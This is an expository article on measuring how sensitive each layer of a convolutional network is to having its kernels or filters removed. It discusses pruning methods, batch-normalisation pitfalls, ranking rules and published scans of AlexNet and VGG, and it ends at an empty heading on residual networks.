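# Layer-wise sensitivity to kernel removal as evidence of where a convolutional network's function is located

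## Kernels, layers and the inference from damage to location

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer applies small grids of learned weights to the output of the layer before it. A trained network can lose most of the weights in some layers with little change in accuracy, but a modest loss in another layer can ruin it. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this difference in AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Intact, AlexNet had the right class among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. Setting a random half of the weights in its first convolutional layer to zero reduced this to 26.9%. The same damage to the third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer left it at 70.8% or more.

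The first layer is the weak spot, though it holds few of the weights. AlexNet's first layer has 34,848 weights, about 1.5% of the total for its five convolutional layers. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes a small network for detecting attacks on internet-connected devices, whose first layer has 192 weights, or 0.7% of the prunable total. When every layer lost 80% of its weights, the network's average score was 0.271. Sparing the first layer kept only 154 more weights but raised the score to 0.529.

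If a network stops recognising photographs once its first layer loses half its weights, the measurement shows only that accuracy fell. It seems natural to conclude that recognition happens in the first layer, and that may be right, but people have drawn at least three different conclusions from this kind of result. Distinguishing between them requires some knowledge of what a layer computes and exactly what is lost when part of it is removed.

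### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Every convolutional layer takes in a stack of channels and puts out a new stack. After the first layer, each channel records how strongly some learned pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position. Such a channel is also called a feature map.

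A kernel is a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, that links one input channel to one output channel. The layer places the kernel over a patch of the input channel, multiplies the nine weights by the nine numbers underneath and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel along and repeats this until it has covered the whole grid. One output channel needs a separate kernel for every input channel. As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) sets out, the layer adds the results of all these kernels position by position, and the sum is the output channel. The full set of kernels behind one output channel is a filter. If xᵢ is the ith of n input channels, Kᵢⱼ the kernel from input i to output j, and ∗ the sliding multiplication, then output channel j is

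zⱼ = K₁ⱼ ∗ x₁ + K₂ⱼ ∗ x₂ + … + Kₙⱼ ∗ xₙ

plus, in many networks, a constant.

A layer that turns 64 channels into 64 new ones with 3 by 3 kernels has 64 filters, one per output channel. Each filter has 64 kernels, one per input channel, so the layer has 4,096 kernels and, at nine weights each, 36,864 weights. *KCP* (2021), which presents a method for pruning kernels, gives the general rule that a layer with m input and n output channels has n filters and m × n kernels. Terms vary between authors, and Cheney and colleagues, for instance, call a filter a node and a single weight a synapse.

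The damage depends a good deal on which of these units someone removes. Deleting one kernel from the 64-channel layer removes one of the 64 terms summed to produce an output channel, so the channel survives in altered form. Deleting a filter removes 64 kernels and the whole channel. It also leaves one kernel in every filter of the next layer without an input. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, delete those kernels too, so if the next layer also has 64 filters, deleting one filter removes 128 kernels in total. Cheney and colleagues found that removing whole filters from AlexNet was almost always more harmful than removing the same share of weights at random. Removing half the first layer's filters eliminated over 95% of the original accuracy, compared with 66% for removing half its weights.

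### What happens between the convolutions

A layer's sums usually pass through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), before they reach the next layer. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, however many layers it had. If damage shifts all of a channel's values below zero, ReLU switches the channel off, and the next layer receives only zeros from it.

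Many networks put another step between the convolution and the ReLU. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training, rescales each channel by the formula

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is a value in the channel, μ is the channel's mean and σ is its standard deviation (strictly, the square root of the variance plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights. All positions in a channel share the same μ, σ, γ and β. During training, μ and σ come from the small batch of images the network is processing. After training, the network uses stored estimates based on many training batches for every image, so the step becomes a fixed linear rescaling. With a stored mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, γ = 1 and β = 0, an input of 6 becomes 1.

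The stored μ and σ describe the intact network. Removing kernels changes the sums x but leaves μ and σ as they were. If all of a filter's weights are set to zero, x is zero everywhere and the batch-normalisation formula returns the constant β − γμ/σ. With the numbers above, that constant is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. With a stored mean of −4, it is +2, and the next layer receives a uniform signal that carries no information about the image. Li and colleagues remove the channel's batch-normalisation weights along with the filter, so no such constant remains. AlexNet predates batch normalisation, so stale statistics do not affect the AlexNet figures.

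A residual network (ResNet) can remain well above chance accuracy after losing an entire layer, because its skip connections carry information around that layer. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the output of a block of layers is y = F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. The added x bypasses those layers on a path with no weights, except where the channel counts differ and a projection has to match them. If all the kernels in the block are removed, F(x) is zero, apart from constants, but x still gets through. AlexNet has no such bypass, so removing all the kernels from any one layer cuts the only route from image to answer, and accuracy falls to chance, which is 0.5% for five guesses among 1,000 classes.

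The same addition limits how filters can be deleted outright. F(x) and x must have matching channels, so, as Li and colleagues point out, deleting output channels from the last layer of a block requires deleting the corresponding channels on the shortcut too. Filters in the first layer of a block can be deleted without changing the shortcut.

### Where removal studies come from

Engineers began cutting pieces out of trained networks to make them smaller, a practice called pruning. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the network's error when it is deleted. Deleting every weight in turn would have taken far too long, so they estimated saliency as hu²/2, where u is the weight and h measures how sharply the error curves upward around its trained value. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, they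 could delete about 60% with almost no change in performance after retraining. The sum of the estimates predicted the damage well for the first 800 or so deletions, but after that the real damage was larger, partly because the sum treats each deletion as independent of the others. From an earlier, bigger network they cut the entire second-to-last layer, which held half of the network's weights. The squared error on the training digits rose tenfold, but the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits. Later work moved from single weights to filters, because a network with fewer filters does fewer multiplications and runs faster on ordinary hardware. To decide how many filters each layer could spare, Li and colleagues pruned one layer at a time and tested the result, which is the basic form of a layer scan.

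The other ancestor is the study of brain damage. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a dead patient nicknamed Tan, after the one sound he could utter. Broca found a lesion in the left frontal lobe and proposed that the region was responsible for the motor side of speech, as *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates’ parietal lobe* recounts. A century later surgeons removed most of the hippocampus from a patient known as H.M., who could then form hardly any new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls this inference from an observed dysfunction to a function the lesion-deficit approach. It provides causal evidence, whereas a brain scan of a healthy person can show only that a region is active during a task. But researchers have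 to work with lesions produced by nature or surgery, and the patient's brain may have been unusual before the damage.

Artificial networks remove that weakness because a researcher can copy a network, damage the copy anywhere, and compare it with the original on identical images. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) explicitly applied the lesion method to artificial networks, removing parts of two very different networks to look for the kind of organisation that lesions had revealed in brains. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on interpretability (the study of how trained networks work inside), likewise treats ablation as the counterpart of the lesion study, based on the same assumption that if damaging a part produces a deficit, the part was involved in producing the behaviour.

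Researchers who prune a network want to know which parts they can remove, while those who run lesion studies want to know what the removed parts did. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) argues that comparing the two kinds of study is inappropriate because their aims differ so much, even though their experimental set-ups are often similar. In practice, the aims can overlap. Li and colleagues set out to make networks more efficient, but they also described their layer scans as "lesion studies" that could help people understand the architectures.

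### Three claims from the same curve

A layer's sensitivity curve plots accuracy against the share of that layer's kernels or filters removed, with every other layer left unchanged. A layer is called sensitive if its curve drops almost at once, and tolerant if its curve stays flat until most of the layer is gone. Published work has used such curves to support three claims, each stronger than the one before.

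The weakest claim is that this trained network, with its other weights unchanged, depends on the sensitive layer's kernels for its current performance. This claim covers only one set of weights and one way of damaging them, and it leaves open what would happen if the other weights were allowed to adjust.

A stronger claim is that accuracy stays flat as kernels are removed because the layer has more capacity than the task requires. Li and colleagues start from the premise that large convolutional networks usually have "significant redundancy among different filters and feature channels". They trained VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each of the network's 512-channel layers could lose at least 60% of its filters with no effect on accuracy. They suggest that these late layers, which work on maps of only 4 by 4 or 2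 by 2 positions, may have no meaningful spatial patterns left to find. Cheney and colleagues also interpret tolerance as redundancy, which they explain in two ways. Several weights may carry copies of the same information, so that the surplus ones are backups, or a filter may rely on only some of its inputs, so that its weights for the other inputs do nothing.

The strongest of the three claims, and the only one properly about location, is that all or most of the network's function is concentrated in the sensitive layer. Dependence on a layer does not imply this. Everything AlexNet can use in a photograph has to pass through 96 first-layer filters, so the network would fail without them even if later layers did all the work of telling cats from dogs. A function is localised in the strict sense only if damage to the part also harms one specified ability much more than others, and a single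 figure for overall accuracy cannot show that.

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2022) come close to the concentration claim in *SBPF*, a pruning method based on layer sensitivity. They explain that the method works because "sensitive layers could maintain more important structured information", while filters in insensitive layers "were less important". However, their sensitivity score is a weighted sum of two measurements taken after further training, rather than the immediate loss of accuracy. For the first, they freeze a layer, train the rest of the network for one pass through the training images, and record the change in accuracy. For the second, they remove up to 96% of the layer's filters at random, retrain the network, and record how far its accuracy remains below the original. A high score on the second measurement identifies a layer whose loss the network cannot compensate for through retraining,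 which is not necessarily the layer whose loss reduces accuracy most at first.

Cugu and Akbas (2021), in *A Deeper Look into Convolutions via Eigenvalue-based Pruning*, call a kernel an "expert kernel" when its absence significantly increases the network's error on new images. Taken literally, this definition means only that the network depends on the kernel. But they also describe a "hidden subset of convolutional neurons" responsible for most of the recognition, and compare expert kernels to the modules of the adult brain that respond to faces. Their training method encouraged such a subset to form. They penalised the size of every weight (L1 regularisation), which drives most weights towards zero, with the stated aim of making the network rely mostly on a small fraction of its parameters. They could then remove about 90% of the weights from a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and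 without further training its accuracy was still 89.1%.

Similar wording appears in work that obtains its score without removing anything. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) aims to estimate the "functional contribution of each layer" from an attribution score, which measures how the intact network uses a layer on real images, and then prunes the layers according to that estimate.

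## Measuring how sensitive each layer is

Unlike an attribution score, a layer scan measures actual damage, and it needs only the trained weights and a set of labelled images. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the test images and record the intact network's accuracy on them, A₀.
2. Choose one convolutional layer, l, and leave every other layer alone.
3. Put the layer's filters in order, for instance from the smallest weights to the largest, or at random.
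4. Remove the first share p of them, say 10%.
5. Test the damaged network on the same images, with no further training.
6. Restore the layer and repeat for larger shares, for new random orders if the order is random, and then for the other layers.

An easy mistake in step 5 is to fine-tune the network before testing it. Fine-tuning lets the remaining weights compensate, so the curve shows what the network can recover rather than what it was relying on. In the VGG-16 that Li and colleagues tested, the late layers could lose at least 60% of their filters without harm before retraining and almost 90% after it.

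If a scan makes R separate removals of share p from layer l, and the accuracy after removal number r is Aₗᵣ(p), the layer's sensitivity at that share is

Sₗ(p) = A₀ − [Aₗ₁(p) + Aₗ₂(p) + … + AₗR(p)] / R

Suppose an intact network scores 93%, and three random removals of half a layer leave it at 81%, 76% and 86%. The mean is 81%, so Sₗ(0.5) is 12 percentage points. The value can also be negative, since Li and colleagues found that pruning some single layers of a 110-layer ResNet slightly improved accuracy.

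A scan of 13 layers that removes nine different shares of each layer's kernels, with ten random draws per share, takes 1,170 tests. If each test uses 10,000 images, the network processes 11.7 million images in total. That is more than the 8 million it would process in 160 passes through a training set of 50,000, though testing on an image takes much less computation than training on it.

To compare layers, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. This can be the threshold share, the smallest p at which accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 5 points. It can also be the area above the curve, up to a flat line at the intact accuracy, which equals the average of Sₗ(p) over all shares from 0 to 1. These two measures can rank the same layers in opposite orders. The invented values below are for a network with an intact accuracy of 90% and a chance level of 10%.

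| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Share at a 5-point loss | Area above curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in layer A (points) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 21% | 16 |
| Loss in layer B (points) | 0 | 2 | 40 | 75 | 80 | 27% | 39 |

Layer A reaches the 5-point loss at a smaller share of kernels removed, but removing kernels from layer B does far more damage over the whole range. The threshold share suits an engineer who can accept losing only a few points. The full curve is better than either summary for judging how much the network depends on a layer, and it takes little space to print.

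### Weights, kernels or filters

Removing the same share of a layer's weights does different damage depending on whether a scan removes single weights, whole kernels or whole filters. Mao, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Regularity of Sparse Structure in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared these units using the same pruning method and training schedule. They cut AlexNet's convolutional layers to 24.8% of their weights, alternating removal with retraining. Top-5 accuracy was then 80.4% when they removed single weights, 79.9% when they removed rows of weights within kernels, and 79.2% when they removed whole kernels. Removing whole filters did the most damage, lowering accuracy by almost a point in the first round alone. Retraining repairs much of the damage, so a scan without it should show wider gaps, as Cheney and colleagues' comparison of weights and filters did.

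In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the gap between removing weights and removing kernels was only 0.27 points. Many of its kernels are 1 by 1, so each contains a single weight, and removing the kernel is the same as removing the weight.

Removing a filter also disables kernels in the next layer, which makes it hard to tell where a function is located. In VGG-16, removing a first-layer filter disables three kernels in the first layer and 64 in the second, so more than 95% of the kernels lost in a "first-layer" scan belong to the second layer. Removing only those 64 second-layer kernels and leaving the first layer intact would produce exactly the same network output. A filter scan therefore measures dependence on the channels that pass between two layers, and it cannot be used to attribute that dependence to either layer.

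Removing individual kernels keeps the damage inside one layer. In *Automatic Pruning for Quantized Neural Networks*, Guerra, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) used this method to scan a version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, whose weights can take only two values. They had trained it on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for the 1,000-class task. Some layers were more sensitive than others, and the sensitivity curves also depended on the order in which the kernels were removed.

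### Which filters go first

Li and colleagues rank filters by their L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. Filters with small weights tend to produce weak channels, so removing them first should do the least harm. On VGG-16, they compared removing the smallest filters first with removing filters at random and removing the largest first. Removing the smallest first preserved accuracy better than random removal for most layers and proportions of filters removed, and for every layer when 90% of the filters were removed. Accuracy dropped quickly when the largest filters were removed first.

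The three removal orders support different conclusions. A flat smallest-first curve shows that the layer contains some set of filters the network can do without. That is all an engineer needs to know, but it doesn't show that the layer tolerates damage in general. Random removal estimates the loss from removing a typical set of filters of a given size, so it is a better basis for comparing the fragility of layers. Largest-first removal is closer to a worst case and can make nearly any layer look fragile.

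Ranking filters by norm can also distort the comparison between layers. Li and colleagues noticed that norms fell steeply from the largest filter to the smallest in the tolerant layers, but were nearly equal in the sensitive ones. The tolerant layers may contain many weak filters, or they may seem more tolerant only because ranking helps them more. When a layer's norms are nearly equal, removing the smallest filters first is close to removing them in an arbitrary order. Removing filters from the same layers in random order would help to separate these explanations, because no layer would benefit from ranking.

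*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) points out a more basic difficulty, which comes from batch normalisation. Multiplying every weight in a filter by ten also multiplies its sums x, their mean μ and their standard deviation σ by ten. The normalised value (x − μ)/σ and the network's output stay the same, but the filter's L1 norm is ten times larger. A filter's norm therefore has no fixed connection with what the filter contributes. It can still be informative in practice, since Li and colleagues' VGG-16 used batch normalisation and removing the filters with the smallest norms first still worked better than removing filters at random.

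Other rules rank channels by their activity on real images. Li and colleagues tried five of them, using each channel's output before batch normalisation and ReLU on all 50,000 training images. Ranking by the channel's average value, by the average size of its values (measured in two ways), or by the variance of that size from image to image did worse than the L1 norm. The fifth rule, based on how much a channel varies across positions within an image, matched or beat the L1 norm until 60% of the filters were gone. Beyond that it did much worse, especially in the first three layers.

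Switching between rules based on norms makes little difference to how filters are ranked. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) compared the L1 norm, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and two rules based on a filter's distance from the others in its layer. In most layers, the rank correlation between any two of these was above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Rules based on activity, gradients (how the error responds to small changes in the weights) or batch-normalisation parameters often gave different rankings from the norms and from one another, with some filters important under one rule and redundant under another.

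Guerra and colleagues got a similarly surprising result when they scored each kernel by the angle between its original weights and the two-valued version that the network uses, with a large angle marking a poor match. The score worked well for choosing individual kernels to remove, but averaging it over a filter's own kernels worked badly for choosing whole filters. Averaging it over the next layer's kernels that use the filter's channel worked much better. This fits the point above that removing a filter is as much an operation on the next layer as on its own.

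### Equal shares and equal numbers

Most scans remove the same share of filters from every layer, but layers differ greatly in width. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer and 512 in its last, so removing 80% leaves about 13 in the first and 102 in the last. Removing a fixed number instead, such as 52 filters from each, takes away 81% of the first layer and 10% of the last.

Suppose the 64-filter layer and the 512-filter layer each need 30 working filters, no matter which. The 64-filter layer fails once it has lost 53% of its filters, and the 512-filter layer only after losing 94%. The wide layer therefore looks far more tolerant when accuracy is plotted against the share of filters removed. The curves would fall at the same point if accuracy were plotted against the number of filters remaining.

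Removing an equal number of filters from each layer also biases the comparison, because filters differ in size. Fifty-two filters from VGG-16's first layer contain 1,404 weights, while 52 from its last contain 239,616. The number of incoming channels matters as well. Li and colleagues found VGG-16's first layer more robust than the next few, and they suggest this is because the 12 filters left after an 80% cut still outnumber the three incoming colour channels. The same cut to the second layer leaves 12 filters for 64 incoming channels. A full curve contains the same measurements whether its horizontal axis shows the number or the percentage of filters removed, so the easiest remedy is to print each layer's width and let readers convert.

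Some pruning methods don't set an amount to remove from each layer. They rank every filter or weight in the network in one list and remove those with the lowest scores, so the scoring rule determines how much each layer loses. Huang and colleagues show why this works poorly when the scores are norms. If a filter has d weights with a mean near zero and standard deviation s, its expected L1 norm is about 0.8 × s × d, so a filter with more inputs scores higher simply because it has more weights. In ResNet-56, filters in the first stage score much lower than later ones, so a single list removes them first. Huang and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores or guaranteeing each layer a minimum number of filters. NVIDIA's pruning tool rescales by default, dividing each norm by the largest in its layer.

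The extreme case is layer collapse. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) defines this as removing every weight in one layer when weights in other layers could have been removed instead. The paper measures pruning by the compression ratio, which is the original number of weights divided by the number left. For a network with N weights in L layers, the highest ratio that avoids collapse is N/L, with one weight left in each layer. A VGG-16 with 15 million weights in 15 layers could in principle shrink a million-fold. Pruning methods other than the paper's own cause layer collapse long before the network reaches its limit, and accuracy then drops suddenly.

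Tanaka and colleagues pruned a 19-layer VGG-19 before any training, and the layer that emptied first depended on the scoring rule:

- Random removal thins all layers equally, so the layer with the fewest weights runs out first.
- Removal by weight size empties the widest layers first, because standard initialisation gives wide layers smaller starting weights.
- Removal by gradient-based scores empties the layer with the most weights first.

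The gradient result follows from a conservation law. The score multiplies each weight by the gradient of the network's output or error with respect to that weight. In a simple network with ReLU-type functions and no added constants, the scores in each layer add up to the same total. If that total is 100, a layer of 1,000 weights has an average score of 0.1, and a layer of a million weights has an average of 0.0001. A single cut-off for the whole network therefore removes weights mainly from the large layer. Tanaka and colleagues prove that removing weights in many small steps and recomputing the scores each time avoids collapse if all the scores are positive.

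These failures don't show what the emptied layer was doing, because the networks had not been trained yet. A one-layer scan avoids this problem because the researcher sets p, but a milder version appears at the right-hand end of its curve. Without skip connections, every curve ends at chance accuracy, and narrow layers come close to it early because removing 94% of a layer's 16 filters leaves only one.

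### Deleting a channel, zeroing it, or zeroing its weights

"Removing a filter" can mean three different operations. Deletion removes the filter, its batch-normalisation parameters and the next layer's matching kernels, leaving a smaller network. Zeroing the filter's feature map keeps the architecture but replaces the channel with zeros as it enters the next layer. These two operations give identical outputs in a network without skip connections, because a kernel applied to zeros adds nothing to a sum. The third operation, zeroing the filter's weights, can give a different result if batch normalisation follows.

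If the convolution has no added constant of its own, the channel then holds the leftover constant given earlier:

c = β − γμ/σ

How abnormal this constant is depends on the channel's stored mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the intact network, y has a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ|, at least on data like the training set. The constant differs from β by γμ/σ, so it lies |μ|/σ standard deviations from the channel's usual mean. It is harmless if the channel's sums were centred near zero, and becomes more extreme as the stored mean grows relative to the spread.

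For a channel with μ = −1.5, σ = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the leftover constant is 0.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, three standard deviations above the usual mean of 0.2. ReLU passes it on unchanged. If the weights of a next-layer kernel add up to 0.5, that kernel adds 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 to its output channel at every position away from the border. The table compares this with the other operations, assuming that the intact channel's values follow a normal distribution.

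| State of the channel | Average value reaching the next layer | Average amount added to the next layer's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Deleted, or map set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Weights set to zero | 2.6 | 1.30 |

Deletion shifts the next layer's sum by −0.21 on average, and zeroing the weights shifts it by +1.09, about five times as far. Both destroy the same information about the image. If c is zero or negative, ReLU turns it into zero and all three operations have the same effect. The difference between their effects therefore varies across channels and layers, which is a problem for a method meant to compare layers.

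Software makes it easy to use the third operation without noticing. The pruning tool in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, multiplies the weights by a mask, which sets the selected ones to zero but leaves the channel in place (*Source code for torch.nn.utils.prune*). In test mode, PyTorch's batch normalisation uses the stored mean and variance by default, so the constant appears. Code that sets the convolution's output to zero before batch normalisation has the same effect. Bragagnolo (2022) notes that pruning usually stops at zeroing weights, and describes *Simplify*, a software tool that deletes the zeroed channels properly. Li and colleagues, however, deleted their filters by building a new network and copying the surviving weights into it.

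Ye and colleagues show that a researcher can also delete a constant channel without changing the output by moving its contribution into the next layer's constants. In the example, that means adding 1.3 to the next layer's constant term or, if batch normalisation follows, subtracting 1.3 from its stored mean. The output stays exactly the same only without padding, the border of zeros that many networks add around a map. Near the edge, a kernel covers some of those zeros, so it adds less than 1.3.

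Skip connections limit the choice further. When Li and colleagues pruned the second layers of ResNet-34's blocks, they also had to delete shortcut channels, so their curve for those layers includes damage to the shortcut. Zeroing the same filters would have left the shortcut intact and measured the effect of losing the filters alone.

A single kernel cannot be deleted, because its output channel still has other inputs. A separate check is needed to measure how much of a collapse comes from the outdated μ and σ, and to test whether recalibrating the network or replacing the removed values with something other than zero prevents it.

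### Accuracy, loss and the number of draws

Accuracy changes only when the network's top guess for an image changes. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and damage lowers this to 0.5, with the runner-up at 0.4. Accuracy stays the same, but the usual training loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the right class's probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.69. Loss can therefore reveal damage in a layer whose accuracy curve is still flat.

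Loss has drawbacks too. It has no upper limit, so a few images that the damaged network gets confidently wrong can dominate the average. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but it stops falling at about chance, so it cannot distinguish between two badly damaged networks. One can rise without the other falling, as happened when Le Cun and colleagues' digit network lost a whole layer. A claim about a particular function also requires per-class accuracy. Accuracy and loss come from the same test run, so there is little reason not to record both.

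The choice of images affects the precision of the measurement and sometimes the result. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is about 0.3 points with 10,000 images and 0.9 with 1,000. Using the same images before and after removal gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured each layer's sensitivity on the training images, while Li and colleagues used a validation set of images kept out of training. Only held-out images can show whether the damage affects performance on new photographs, which is what people normally mean by the network's ability.

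Random removal adds another source of error. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to remove half the filters from a layer of 64, and a scan tests only a handful. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 6 points, the mean of ten draws has a standard error of 1.9 points, and halving that error takes 40 draws. With ten draws per layer, a loss of 12 points in one layer and 15 in another would not be good evidence that the layers differ in sensitivity.

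Results still vary somewhat after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues removed a random 10% or 20% of the filters in every layer of VGG-16 and VGG-19, fine-tuned the networks and repeated this 20 times for each setting. The best and worst results differed by 0.3 to 1.9 points, although the removed filters had almost equal scores under the rules being studied. They conclude that such scores may not represent a filter's importance at all.

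Removing the smallest kernels first gives the same result each time, so it needs only one run for each share of kernels removed, but the smooth curve can make the result look more certain than it is. Repeating removals on one trained network does not show how its layers would compare if it were trained again from different starting weights. Measuring that requires scanning several separately trained copies.

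### What to state with the curve

A description of a layer's sensitivity should include the network's training history as well as its architecture. In *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Pre-Training on the Pruning*, Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, starting from either random weights or weights trained on ImageNet. They then pruned filters by L1 norm, retraining after each cut and continuing while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The last convolutional layer kept only 6% of its parameters in the network that started from ImageNet weights, compared with 56% in the one that started from random weights. These figures include the effect of retraining, so they are not raw sensitivities, but they show that the layer's tolerance to pruning depends on how the network was trained.

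Published scans also differ in most of the choices above. In *Efficient Hardware Realization of Convolutional Neural Networks using Intra-Kernel Regular Pruning*, for example, Yang, Faraj and colleagues (2018) kept every kernel but removed the same number of weights from each, following a limited set of patterns.

| Scan | Network and images | Unit removed | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Filter | Smallest, random or largest L1 norm; channel activity |
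| Guerra and colleagues | Two-valued ResNet-18, ImageNet | Kernel | Mismatch with the two-valued weights, in both directions; random |
| Yang and colleagues | Small eight-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Weights within each kernel | Pattern that keeps the largest weights |
| Hubens and colleagues | VGG-16, MNIST (handwritten digits) | Filter | Smallest L1 norm |

A difference between two of these curves could come from the networks, the images or the method of damage. For a reader to compare one curve with another, its description should state:

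- the architecture, the width of each layer, the training data and the starting weights;
- the test images and their number, and whether the network had trained on them;
- the unit removed and the ranking rule, including any data used for ranking;
- the shares tested and the number of filters or kernels left at each;
- the exact operation, including what happened to batch normalisation, the next layer's kernels and any shortcut;
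- whether any fine-tuning or recalibration came before the test;
- the intact score, the chance level and the measure used;
- the number of random draws and of separately trained networks, with the spread across each.

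## What published scans found, and where they disagree

Researchers ran most of the published layer scans between 2016 and 2021 on AlexNet, the VGG family and the first ResNets, which were designed between 2012 and 2015, so the results may not carry over to newer designs. Even on these networks, the scans disagree about which layers are sensitive. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below show accuracy after removal, with no fine-tuning.

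### Networks without skip connections

AlexNet is the clearest case of early layers mattering most. Cheney and colleagues found that removing a random half of a layer's weights did severe damage in the first layer but little in the last three. In the second layer, the same removal lowered top-5 accuracy from 79.1% to 60.7%. Each figure is an average over three to five random draws. Removing 30% of the first layer's weights did more harm than removing 70% from any of the last three layers.

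The accuracy curves also differed in shape between layers. Removing individual weights from the first layer reduced accuracy almost linearly, while for later layers accuracy stayed fairly flat and then dropped. When whole filters were removed, accuracy fell almost linearly for the later layers but dropped sharply from the start for the first layer, where removing 30% of the filters eliminated over 70% of the network's performance. Cheney and colleagues infer that the first-layer filters are "codependent", meaning that one filter's output carries little information for the next layer without the others.

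The VGG-16 that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 shows a different order of sensitivity. Its first layer was less sensitive to kernel removal than the next few, and the six 512-channel layers at the end were even less sensitive. When they pruned the whole network, they removed half the kernels from layer 1 and from each of layers 8 to 13, and none from layers 2 to 7.

Cheney and colleagues also tested a VGG-16, theirs trained on ImageNet, but they added random noise to the weights instead of removing any. Early layers were again the most fragile, except for the second, block1_conv2. Noise as large as the spread of that layer's weights reduced the network's performance by only 3.56%, and noise twice as large reduced it by 15.3%. Li and colleagues had found the same layer sensitive to filter removal. The difference could come from the method, since noise leaves every channel in place,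 or from the different training images.

VGG networks arrange their convolutional layers in five groups, each followed by a pooling step that halves the height and width of the feature maps. In *Lazy Evaluation of Convolutional Filters*, Leroux, Bohez and colleagues (2016) scanned the 19-layer VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, and chose which channels to remove separately for each image. They summed the absolute values in each of a layer's feature maps, set the maps with the smallest totals to zero and recorded the network's output. The most sensitive layer was conv2_2, the second layer of the second group, and even the first layer was less sensitive. In the last convolutional layer, they could ignore up to 80% of the 512 filters with a 0.4% loss in accuracy.

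The 80% in that last figure is a different set of filters for each photograph, so every filter may be essential for some photographs. The figure therefore doesn't show that the layer has some 400 spare filters. Leroux and colleagues expected the late filters to be highly specialised, and a layer of specialised filters would give this result. Li and colleagues removed the same filters for all images, so their curve does show that VGG-16's late layers contain filters the network can do without on CIFAR-10.

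*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also scanned VGG-19 on ImageNet, but found the most sensitive layers much later in the network. The experimenters removed 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each layer's filters, in groups with similar weights. The worst damage came from layers 33 and 46 in the software's list. If that list follows PyTorch's usual numbering, these are the eleventh and fifteenth of the 16 convolutional layers. Two features of the method could explain part of the difference from Leroux and colleagues' result. Removing similar filters together also removes the filters most likely to substitute for each other. This version of VGG-19 also has batch normalisation, and the experimenters zeroed weights and biases without deleting the channels, which can leave a constant signal in those channels.

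Zhang, Davoodi and Hu (2019), in *Efficient Inference of CNNs via Channel Pruning*, contradict the early-layer pattern more directly. In their scan of VGG-16 on ImageNet, early layers were more robust than later ones when each lost the same share of its input channels. Their method also adjusts the weights that remain. In the notation used earlier, output channel j is the sum of the terms Kᵢⱼ ∗ xᵢ over all input channels i. After removing some of the inputs, Zhang and colleagues give each surviving input its own factor aᵢ, chosen so that

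zⱼ ≈ Σ aᵢ (Kᵢⱼ ∗ xᵢ), summed over the surviving inputs,

comes as close as possible to the original output. No training takes place, but the network does get some help in compensating. Their curves show whether the remaining channels can be recombined to replace the missing ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that edges, colours and corners are easy to rebuild from one another, while the features in later layers are more complex and closely tied to particular classes. The early channels could well be replaceable in this sense even if the unadjusted network relies on all of them, so their finding is compatible with the fragile early layers in Leroux and colleagues' scan.

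The scans are also harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues label a removed channel by the layer it enters, whereas Leroux and colleagues label it by the layer it leaves. Removing an input channel from conv2_2 is the same operation as removing a filter from conv2_1. The channels that Leroux and colleagues found most important are the inputs of conv3_1, which is not among the five layers whose curves Zhang and colleagues print.

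### Residual networks

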